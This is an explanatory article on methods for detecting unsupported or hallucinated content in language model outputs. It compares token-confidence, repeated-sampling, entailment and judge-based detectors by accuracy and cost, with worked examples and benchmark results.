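# The cost and accuracy of methods for detecting unsupported content in language model outputs

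## What unsupported content is and how detectors are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. This procedure does not guarantee that the text is true. A model can summarise a contract and include a clause that the contract does not contain, or answer a history question with the wrong date, and the faulty sentence usually reads as smoothly as the sentences around it. Researchers and journalists call such mistakes hallucinations. A more exact name is unsupported content, which means a statement in a model's output that the given source does not back or, where there is no source, that is false.

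Companies use language models to produce too many outputs for people to check them all by hand, so researchers have built automatic detectors. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an output is to contain unsupported content. Some detectors cost almost nothing because they reuse numbers the model already computed while writing. Others cost more because they call a large model again for every answer. Whether the more expensive detectors work better depends a good deal on what counts as an error and how detectors are scored.

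### Contradiction, addition and falsehood

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations from a model's internal attention patterns, gives the example of a model that has a document containing the sentence "Google was founded in 2001". When a user asks for the founding year, the model answers 1998. The answer is true but unsupported, because it contradicts the document. If the document had given no year, 1998 would be an addition, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If there were no document and the model answered 2001, the answer would be factually false.

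The distinction between contradiction and addition goes back to work on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark unsupported passages in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. A passage was intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added something new. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one unsupported passage. Most of these passages were additions, and over 90% of the additions were wrong, so a detector that treated every addition as an error would be mistaken about fewer than 10% of them.

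With newer models, most unsupported claims can be true. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) gave several small models questions together with Wikipedia passages. They split the long answers into single claims and labelled each claim separately for whether the passages supported it and whether it was true. For Llama 3B Instruct, the passages did not support 62.6% of the claims, yet 91% of all claims were true and only 5.8% were false. Even if every false or unverifiable claim was also unsupported, about 86% of the unsupported claims would still be true. The prompt told the model to draw equally on the passages and on its own knowledge, so 62.6% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. But on these answers, a detector that flags every unsupported claim would flag about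 six claims in ten, when only about one in seventeen is false.

Researchers disagree about whether those alarms are mistakes. Fadeeva and colleagues hold that a true statement is not a hallucination, wherever the model got it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination relative to the model's input or training data. By that definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is wrong but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The distinction may help a developer understand why the model failed, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

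Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace disputes over what counts as a hallucination to unstated choices about what serves as the reference for truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. In their example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone working on summarisation would probably count this as an error, while someone working on general question answering would not. Requiring every statement to be supported by the supplied text makes sense for a contract or a patient's record, because a reader needs to be able to trace each statement to the file, but it can penalise useful knowledge when a general assistant is working with a few search results.

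The choice of what counts as a hallucination can also decide which detector looks best. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) used 2,526 bibliography entries to test tools that look for invented citations. When they re-scored the results so that a real work cited with wrong details no longer counted as a hallucination, a different tool came first.

### With a source and without one

In the grounded setting, a detector can compare the answer with a supplied document. Summarisation is grounded, and so is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from passages fetched by a search step. In the closed-book setting, the model answers from memory without a supplied document, so a detector has to use indirect evidence, such as the probability the model assigned to its own words or whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

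A detector that compares answers with sources can check a closed-book answer only if someone first finds a source. A detector can score a grounded answer by the model's confidence alone, but it then ignores the source, which is the most useful evidence. Grounded checks also miss errors that an answer repeats from the document. If the document wrongly gives 2001 as Google's founding year, an answer of 2001 passes.

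### Four families of detector

Token confidence scores an answer using the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, describe two ways to combine these probabilities. One is the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L) for an answer of L tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because of their length. The other is the smallest single probability. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.62 and the minimum is 0.3, so the minimum is more sensitive to one doubtful token. Neither method needs another model call, but both need access to the token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

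Semantic similarity needs only text. An embedding model turns two texts into vectors u and v, and the detector computes the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The method is quick, but similarity in meaning is only a rough measure of support. A sentence saying Google was founded in 1998 and one saying it was founded in 2001 share a topic and nearly all their words, even though they contradict each other.

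Entailment checking, also called natural language inference, uses a trained classifier that takes a source text and a claim and returns the probabilities that the source implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The last label, usually called "neutral", corresponds to an addition. The user needs the source and often has to split the answer into claims first, but doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer. In their summarisation study, Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than word-overlap and embedding-similarity scores did.

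A judge is a language model that receives the answer, the source if there is one, and written instructions. Bouchard and Chauhan had theirs reply "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", and scored these replies 1, 0 and 0.5. Any model with an ordinary text interface can serve as a judge, including the one that wrote the answer. Judges are the easiest detectors to adapt, because the instructions can specify whether a true statement that is missing from the source counts as an error. Each check requires at least one model call.

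Similarity and entailment can each be used to test support, by comparing an answer with a source, or consistency, by comparing it with other answers the same model gives to the same question (repeated sampling). If the model with the faulty Google document answers 1998 ten times out of ten, its answers are perfectly consistent, but the document doesn't support them. A model asked to name one of Google's founders may answer Larry Page on one try and Sergey Brin on the next, which looks inconsistent although a source would support both answers. Bouchard and Chauhan used cosine similarity and entailment only to compare sampled answers, so their results for those scores are little evidence of how well the scores work for checking answers against documents.

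### Why detectors need examples of errors

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a detector could learn to detect hallucinations from true statements alone. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model the truth as one unknown set of statements from an infinite list of candidate sets. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. At each step, it can check whether a candidate set contains a given statement and whether the language model can produce that statement. It then guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. The detector succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every guess is correct.

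They proved that success is possible exactly when the detector could also work out which candidate set is the true one. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed, in work from the 1960s to 1980, that this is impossible for most collections, because true examples can never rule out a candidate that contains all the truths plus some falsehoods. If the detector also sees falsehoods labelled as such, it only has to wait for one that the language model can produce, and this works for every countable collection.

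The theorem differs from practical detection in that it concerns whether a model makes any errors at all, rather than whether a particular answer is wrong, and it allows unlimited time. It also leaves open how many labelled errors are enough. Supplying a document changes the problem too, because the detector then has a reference to check against. Regardless of the theorem, practitioners need labelled errors to choose the score above which a detector raises a flag, to calibrate scores as probabilities, and to measure accuracy.

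### Hits and false alarms

If 50 of 1,000 answers (5%) are unsupported and a detector flags 45 of them, its recall (the share of unsupported answers that it flags) is 90%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 supported answers, its false positive rate is 10%. Its precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsupported) is then 45/140, or 32%, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms despite the high recall and low false positive rate.

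Two other common measures each combine two rates into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.47 here. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of supported answers that the detector does not flag, which is (90% + 90%)/2 = 90% here. It is fairer than plain accuracy because a detector that never flags anything would score 95% on plain accuracy in this example, but 50% on balanced accuracy.

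So the same detector scores 0.47 or 90% depending on the measure. F1 and precision move with the share of unsupported answers in the test set, and balanced accuracy does not. Keeping recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 10%, the results for 1,000 answers are:

| Share unsupported | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.90 | 90% |
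| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 0.78 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.47 | 90% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 0.26 | 90% |

Many benchmarks contain a far higher share of errors than ordinary use does, so a detector's precision is higher on them than it would be in practice. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that an answer is unsupported, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. If 5% of answers are unsupported, and a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, the odds are (5/95) × (0.9/0.1) = 0.47, which is a precision of 32%.

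A detector can have higher precision, meaning that a larger share of its flags are correct, while missing more errors. In citation tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the bad entries with a false positive rate of 5%, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% with a rate of 15%. If 2% of citations are bad, which the researchers consider realistic for a conference, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with about 11% of Claude's. A conference that wants to accuse few innocent authors might prefer Gemini even though it misses more than half the errors, but a hospital looking for errors in drug doses surely would not.

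*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, provides similar evidence from unaltered text. It includes 1,161 authentic reviews, in which experts found 20 hallucinations. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B that the researchers trained for the task found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, a precision of 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, found 17 with a false positive rate of 0.3%, or about three false alarms. Its false positive rate on citations was about fifty times higher, so a rate measured on one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate on another.

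*HalluDetect* (2025) reports that two ready-made detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM-2.1, caught at least 97% of the errors in a legal chatbot's answers, but with a precision of about 30%. Precision was low because they kept flagging suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, which no source document would contain.

All of these figures depend on where the user sets the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a random unsupported output scores higher than a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It is useful for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales. However, it averages over all thresholds, including those with false positive rates too high for practical use.

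AUROC also depends heavily on the setting. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) computed 46 scores, mostly based on token probabilities, repeated sampling or the model's internal states, for three small, older models. On short closed-book questions, all six families of score beat chance (0.5). On RAGTruth, a set of grounded answers in which people marked the unsupported passages, the averages were much closer to 0.5. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and for Llama-2-13B the best predictor on RAGTruth was answer length, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.69 for the best uncertainty score.

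Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, got better results in the grounded setting. After matching answers for length, they reached 0.81 to 0.91 with perplexity, a score based on the average log probability of the tokens. But the errors they tested were targeted edits to answers, and a model may well assign a lower probability to an inserted falsehood than to one it generated itself. They also found that perplexity's usefulness depends on retrieval, because when the passages do not settle the question, the model can answer from memory and give high probability to an unsupported claim.

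### Calls, money and delay

A detector's overhead is usually reported as the number of extra model calls per answer, the money spent per thousand checks, or the delay before the user sees the answer. Detectors often rank differently on these three measures.

Bouchard and Chauhan sampled 15 additional answers per question in their experiments. These 15 calls can run in parallel and the answers can be short, so the wait may be little longer than for one call. A judge that reasons at length makes a single call but can take much longer. In the citation tests of Kim and colleagues, every model made one call per entry, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, had a median time of about 19 seconds, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for models that answered directly.

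The cost of using a judge grows with the amount of text it processes. At $1 per million input tokens, for example, reading a 4,000-token source once per answer costs $4 per thousand answers. If the judge checks ten claims per answer and rereads the source for each one, that cost rises to $40.

Fadeeva and colleagues timed several detectors on answers that took an average of 2.2 seconds to write. Token probabilities added less than 0.1 seconds. AlignScore, a small model that checks a claim against a text, added 0.5 seconds, and asking the model to assess its own answer added 1.3 seconds. Bouchard and Chauhan, however, advise against entailment scores where speed matters and count judges among the faster options. The two findings are compatible because checking one short answer against its source takes a single comparison, whereas one of the consistency scores built on 15 samples takes 30.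 That score compares each sample with the original answer in both directions, and the model has to generate the samples first.

A small detector can therefore be part of an expensive system. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector whose final step is a tiny statistical classifier, but warns that the classifier's size does not make the detector cheap, because the full cost includes repeated generations, computing 36 input features, delay and false alarms. Some systems save money with a cascade, which sends a case to a more expensive detector only when a cheap one cannot settle it.

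False alarms can easily be the largest cost of using a detector. If a person needs three minutes to check a flag, the 140 flags in the example of 1,000 answers take seven hours, and nearly five of those hours are spent on answers that were fine. Among the cheap models that Kim and colleagues tried, the smaller open ones flagged more than 95% of all citations, so a person would still have to check almost all of them.

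## Token confidence and repeated sampling compared on question answering

UQLM is an open-source Python toolkit of detectors that need no source document. Bouchard and Chauhan, researchers at the healthcare company CVS Health, built it and tested its detectors in 2025 on 1,000 closed-book questions from each of six public sets. GSM8K and SVAMP contain maths word problems, CSQA and AI2-ARC contain multiple-choice questions, and PopQA and NQ-Open contain factual questions with short open answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered every question once, and the detectors had to find the wrong answers. Each model then answered every question 15 more times, which gave the sampling detectors 360,000 extra answers to compare.

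### Two token scores

UQLM's two token scores are the geometric mean and the minimum described earlier. Bouchard and Chauhan call them the length-normalised token probability (LNTP) and the minimum token probability (MTP).

Suppose a model answers a question with "The museum opened to the public in 1887." The answer is ten tokens long, with the year split into "188" and "7". Nine tokens have a probability of 0.98, but the "7" has only 0.20 because several other digits were about as likely. The geometric mean, LNTP, is (0.98⁹ × 0.20)^(1/10) = 0.84, while the minimum, MTP, is 0.20. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the answer under MTP but not under LNTP. The doubtful digit has less effect on LNTP in a longer answer. With 39 tokens at 0.98 and one at 0.20, LNTP is 0.94.

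On the benchmark, however, the two scores had very similar AUROCs. This is probably because many of the answers were just a number, a letter or a name, and for a one-token answer the two scores are identical.

Both scores take almost no extra computation when the provider returns the token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan could not compute them for GPT-3.5 because their access to the model did not include probabilities.

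The weakness of both scores is that they measure the model's confidence in its exact words rather than in the fact. The museum answer could have begun with "The" (probability 0.45) or "It" (0.40), so its MTP would be at most 0.45 even if the model gave the year a probability of 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 would then falsely flag the answer because of its wording.

More seriously, a model that has learned a wrong date from its training data can give every token of the wrong answer a high probability. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) includes an extreme case, the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA. On trivia questions from TriviaQA, its mean confidence was 0.951 for correct answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.50, no better than chance, on all three question sets in the study. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in masked words over many steps instead of writing from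 left to right, so its confidence is not quite the same quantity as LNTP.

### Asking again

A model without a firm answer will often give a different one when asked again. Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales used this to detect unsupported content in SelfCheckGPT (2023). The method samples several further answers to the same prompt, compares each sentence of the original answer with them, and treats a sentence as suspect if the samples do not support it. The researchers tried several ways to compare them, including overlap of word sequences, similarity of word embeddings, and multiple-choice questions generated from the answer. None of these needs token probabilities, so the method works with any model that returns text.

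UQLM compares short answers as a whole. Its simplest sampling score is the share of samples that match the original exactly, and another is the average cosine similarity between the original and the samples. A third, the non-contradiction probability, uses an entailment classifier. If c(a, b) is the probability the classifier gives to a contradiction between a and b, then for an original answer y and m samples s₁, …, s_m:

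NCP = 1 − (1/m) × Σ [c(y, s_j) + c(s_j, y)] / 2

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal tested in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. An entailment classifier first sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If P(C) is the share of answers in cluster C, then:

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

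Suppose the museum question produces five answers: "1887", "It opened in 1887", "The museum opened in 1887", "1889" and "It opened in 1889". The first three imply one another when read with the question, and so do the last two, so the answers form two clusters with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.67, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and log 5 = 1.61 if they all differed. UQLM converts the entropy to a confidence score by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 1 − 0.67/1.61 = 0.58.

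Exact matching would give the answer "1887" a score of 0 here, because no other answer repeats it word for word. Clustering by meaning avoids that mistake, but it can count an extra detail as disagreement. "March 1887" implies "1887" but not the reverse, so a strict rule that requires implication in both directions puts them in separate clusters.

Semantic entropy also gives all five answers the same score, because it describes the set as a whole. The non-contradiction probability scores the original answer against the other four. With a perfect classifier, an original answer of "1887" contradicts two of them and scores 0.5, while "1889" contradicts three and scores 0.25.

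### What sampling costs

Every sample is another model call, and the number of comparisons depends on the score. The non-contradiction probability compares the samples only with the original, but semantic entropy can require comparing all 16 answers with one another, which takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. For 1,000 answers, the additional work is:

| Detector | Extra generations | Pairs to compare |
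|---|---|---|
| LNTP or MTP | 0 | 0 |
| Non-contradiction, 5 samples | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Non-contradiction, 15 samples | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 samples | 5,000 | up to 15,000 |
| Semantic entropy, 15 samples | 15,000 | up to 120,000 |

Bouchard and Chauhan used 15 samples per question to make their comparison of detectors robust, and found that each additional sample helped less than the one before. Using five would cut the extra generations by two-thirds. Running all the detectors took between half an hour and three hours per 1,000 questions on a machine with one modest graphics card, or roughly 2 to 11 seconds per question. That is acceptable for checking a batch of answers overnight, but slow for a chatbot.

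Long answers take much more computation to score. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, asked four models for paragraphs about rivers and edible mushrooms. The paragraphs contained about 32 claims on average. To score the claims, they drew 10 more paragraphs per question, made 21 calls to a second model to extract the claims and merge duplicates, and checked every distinct claim against every sampled paragraph, which takes at least 320 entailment checks for an average paragraph. The best sampling scores reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72, lower than on most of the short questions.

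### Results on the six question sets

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested three language models as judges, which rated each answer from 0 to 100 (another version of the paper uses the three verdicts described earlier). Finally, they combined the individual scores into an ensemble using a weighted average. They tuned the weights on graded answers and tested the ensemble on answers not used for tuning.

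The best AUROC for each model and question set was as follows. Where the table names no detector, the ensemble was best.

| Question set | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| PopQA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.72 (cosine similarity) | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SVAMP | 0.88 (semantic entropy) | 0.89 (MTP) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
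| CSQA | 0.87 (GPT-4o judge) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AI2-ARC | 0.90 | 0.93 (LNTP) | 0.91 | 0.86 (LNTP) |

The ensemble performed best in 18 of the 24 comparisons. In three of the other six, the best detector was a token score that required no extra computation.

Excluding the ensemble, a sampling score was best in 11 of the 24 comparisons, a judge in 8 and a token score in 5. This tally puts token confidence at a slight disadvantage. Token scores were available in only 18 comparisons, because GPT-3.5 returned no probabilities. There were also only two token scores, against five sampling scores and three judges, and a group with more methods is more likely to include the best one.

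Among the sampling scores, semantic entropy or non-contradiction performed best in 18 of 24 comparisons. Both use an entailment classifier, which can distinguish contradictory dates that embeddings tend to treat as similar. Of the three judges, GPT-4o was the best in 19 comparisons, while GPT-3.5 did little better than chance on GSM8K, whichever model had written the answers.

The ensemble also had the highest F1 in 16 of 24 comparisons, but a high F1 on an easy question set gives little information about how many errors a detector catches. Bouchard and Chauhan treated correct answers as the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the detector accepts. On AI2-ARC, the ensemble reached an F1 of 0.99 for GPT-4o, with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00. A detector that accepted every answer would score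 about as well if the model were right 99% of the time.

The researchers also measured accuracy after discarding low-scoring answers. On PopQA, Gemini 1.0 Pro was right only 15% of the time. Keeping only answers that scored at least 0.6 on the best sampling detector raised its accuracy to 69%. But only about 150 of every 1,000 answers were right, so even if the filter kept all of those, it could have kept at most 217 answers, leaving at least 78% of the questions unanswered. That may still be the right outcome for a model this weak on the subject, since most of the answers the filter removed were wrong.

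### When the samples hardly vary

On the two multiple-choice sets, discarding answers that sampling detectors scored low did not improve Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy, because the model almost always picked the same option when resampled. On average, 99% of its samples matched the original answer exactly on CSQA, and about 100% did on AI2-ARC.

Token confidence can still work in such cases. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.99, all 15 samples will be B about 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵ = 0.86). At 0.9999, they will nearly always all be B. The samples usually look the same in both cases, but the less certain answer may be wrong more often. This fits the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on AI2-ARC, where sampling failed and LNTP reached an AUROC of 0.93, the highest in the benchmark.

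Consistent wrong answers are a bigger problem for repeated sampling. *The Detectability Gap* measured how often four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave such answers. The researchers asked each model every question three times and counted the question as an error if none of the three answers contained the right one. They separated errors in which at least two answers agreed from those in which all three differed. For example, when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball all three times, although he is a footballer.

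Disagreement between samples distinguished scattered errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but for repeated errors the AUROCs were only 0.34 to 0.55, which is about chance or worse. The researchers warn that this comparison is partly circular because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the groups fixed and measured variation in two other ways, by the words the full responses shared and by the distance between their embeddings. The AUROC gap between scattered and repeated errors shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but repeated errors remained harder to detect for every model on every question set. The new measures used the same three samples, so they are not fully independent evidence.

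Repeated errors were also common. They made up 59% to 77% of all errors for LLaDA, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, but only 16% to 30% for Dream, another diffusion model. An average can hide how poorly disagreement between samples detects these errors. On TriviaQA, this measure had an overall AUROC of 0.61 for LLaDA, which combines 0.96 for scattered errors with 0.51 for repeated errors, which were more than three-quarters of the total. More samples would not help much with a repeated error like "baseball", because the model would probably give the same answer again.

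Whether a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples or gives different ones depends partly on the model. On 181 of 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA repeated its wrong answer while Dream's wrong answers varied. The reverse happened on only 17. So a developer who changes the model should retest the sampling detector, even if the questions stay the same.

### Newer models

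All the models in the 2025 benchmark are now old. In their 2026 follow-up, Chauhan and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 samples per question and a wider set of tasks. The next table shows the AUROC of the best token score, then of the best text-only sampling score. BigMath and OpenR1-Math test maths, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge.

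| Model | BigMath | OpenR1-Math | DROP | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.78 |

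Sampling did better than token confidence in seven of the ten comparisons for the Gemini models, but in only three of ten for the GPT models. For GPT-4o, ten extra generations per question improved detection by almost nothing. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, they improved it from near chance to good. Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so a test split of 300 questions contained only about 18 errors.

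The calibration figures help explain the failure on SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly, and its token scores were off by 0.46 on average. This is the error one would expect if the model gave nearly every answer, right or wrong, a probability close to 1.

Reasoning may explain the difference between the model families. Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason at length before it writes an answer. Once it has settled on a name or a number, it may assign a probability near 1 to the tokens that state it, even if the reasoning was wrong. Asking again produces new reasoning, which can reach a different answer, so repeated sampling would still detect the uncertainty. Chauhan and colleagues reported the difference but did not test this explanation.

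A model's reasoning can also contain errors that neither method is designed to find. Wang, Su and colleagues argue in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* that most detectors measure only uncertainty about the final answer, and often miss false or contradictory steps in the reasoning. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning every time it is asked. This may not matter to a user who reads only the answer, but it does to someone who relies on the explanation.

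In the follow-up, the best ensemble trained on 70% of the graded answers beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and task. Training on as few as 100 graded answers gave much of the gain. The comparison favoured the single scores, because the researchers picked the best one using the test data. The gains in AUROC were often only 0.01 to 0.04, but they were larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths, where AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.88 on BigMath and from 0.83 to 0.90 on OpenR1-Math.

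Combining token scores alone helped much less. These ensembles beat their best member in 11 of 20 cases, compared with 19 of 20 for ensembles that needed only text. The token scores all draw on the same few probabilities, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Ensembles that include sampling are more expensive, because the developer has to pay for every sample. Chauhan and colleagues call the additional cost of an ensemble negligible, but they mean the cost of grading answers, which a developer would also need to do to choose a single detector.

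### Scores from a single pass

Several groups have tried to get the benefit of sampling without the extra generations, usually by using the model's internal activations while it generates one answer. Kossen and colleagues proposed semantic entropy probes in 2024. They run the full sampling procedure on a set of training questions, then train a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from the activations. Each new answer then needs only one generation. However, even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time, because semantic entropy is low when the samples agree.

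A related approach uses an uncertainty quantification head, a small trained module that checks a language model's internal states for signs of hallucination. *Truth from uncertainty*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, presents these heads as a more efficient alternative to looking facts up or cross-checking answers with other systems.

There is some evidence that a single generation contains information that repeated sampling misses. For the two diffusion models, *The Detectability Gap* trained a detector on data from a single generation, using the step at which each answer token became fixed and how confidence changed around that point. On repeated errors, the detector reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 to 0.52 for disagreement between samples. Repeated errors were still harder to detect than scattered ones, and models that write from left to right have no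 such record of steps.

Methods that read activations also require access to the model's internals, which users of GPT and Gemini do not have. Chauhan and colleagues leave open whether combining such scores could match sampling on open models with less computation. For closed models, making one extra call to ask the model whether its own answer is true is cheaper than drawing ten samples. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method reached an AUROC of 0.86 on both maths sets but only 0.64 on SimpleQA.

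## Amazon's method for choosing detectors under a fixed budget

A developer with a budget of five extra model calls per answer could use them for five more samples, five different questions to a judge, or a mixture. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to make this choice from labelled examples. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, took seven existing detectors and three new variants of one of them, turned each score into a probability, and searched for the combination that detected errors best within a fixed number of calls.

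### P(True) and its variants

P(True) is a judge reduced to the probability of one word. The prompt contains a question and an answer, and tells the model to reply only "True" or "False". The detector then reads the probabilities the model gives to those two words as its next token:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.15, P(True) is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This probability is more informative than a bare verdict, and the model generates only one token to produce it. The method needs token probabilities from the checking model, but not from the model that wrote the answer. If they are unavailable, the developer can ask the checking model several times and count the replies, or ask it to state a probability as a number.

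*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True). Larger models were generally better at assessing their own answers, but without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer tasks, so sampling and self-assessment already seemed to complement each other.

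Valentin and colleagues added three variants in which the model checks for contradictions. In P(InputContradict), the model judges whether the input and output are free of contradictions. In P(SelfContradict), it is given only the output and judges whether the output is consistent with itself. In P(FactContradict), it judges whether the output agrees with established facts. Despite the names, a high score means no contradiction. None of these variants checks for added information, so an invented detail that contradicts nothing should pass.

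### Calibration over overlapping groups

Calibration uses labelled answers to correct raw scores, so that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. The usual methods apply the same correction to every answer, so errors in opposite directions on different kinds of question can cancel out and go unnoticed. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of questions about state capitals and requests for academic citations. Suppose 100 answers of each kind all score 0.8, and 95 of the capitals but only 65 of the citations are correct. The score looks calibrated because 160 of the 200 answers, or 80%, are correct, but it is 0.15 too low for capitals and 0.15 too high for citations.

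Multicalibration requires the score to be right within each group too. The groups can overlap, because a question can be about law and also ask for a citation, so a correction to one group can upset another. The algorithm therefore makes one correction at a time:

1. Round every score to a grid, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on.
2. For each group and each score level p, compute the gap Δ between the share of correct answers and p.
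3. Find the group and level where Δ², multiplied by the share of all answers that fall there, is largest.
4. Add Δ to those scores, round again, and repeat until the remaining errors are below a chosen limit.

In the example, the citations would move from 0.8 to 0.65. Valentin and colleagues had no ready-made groups, so they clustered embeddings of each input and output, allowing a text to belong partly to several clusters.

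Multicalibration can fit noise when a group contains few labelled answers at a given score. Detommaso and colleagues measured this on MMLU, a set of exam questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Averaged over four models, the uncalibrated scores had a Brier score of 0.305. The basic multicalibration algorithm reduced it to 0.252, but a single rescaling of all scores, with no groups, reduced it to 0.228. A version of multicalibration with safeguards against overfitting reached 0.225, so using groups improved little on rescaling alone.

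Calibration also had mixed results in the Amazon experiments. On the summaries in HaluEval, it improved the Brier score of P(True) from 0.385 to 0.198 and its accuracy from 0.61 to 0.69. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against documents, P(InputContradict) was already good, and calibration reduced its accuracy from 0.94 to 0.93.

### Combining the scores and searching for the best set

Valentin and colleagues combined the calibrated scores s₁, …, s_N with logistic regression:

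z = b + Σ wₙ × log[sₙ / (1 − sₙ)], probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The labelled answers determine the constant b and the weights wₙ. Suppose b is 0, P(True) gives 0.8 and has a weight of 0.5, and SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples, gives 0.3 and has a weight of 1. Then z = 0.5 × 1.39 − 0.85 = −0.15, and the combined probability is 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag the answer, although P(True) alone would have accepted it. More complex models, such as random forests, did not do significantly better.

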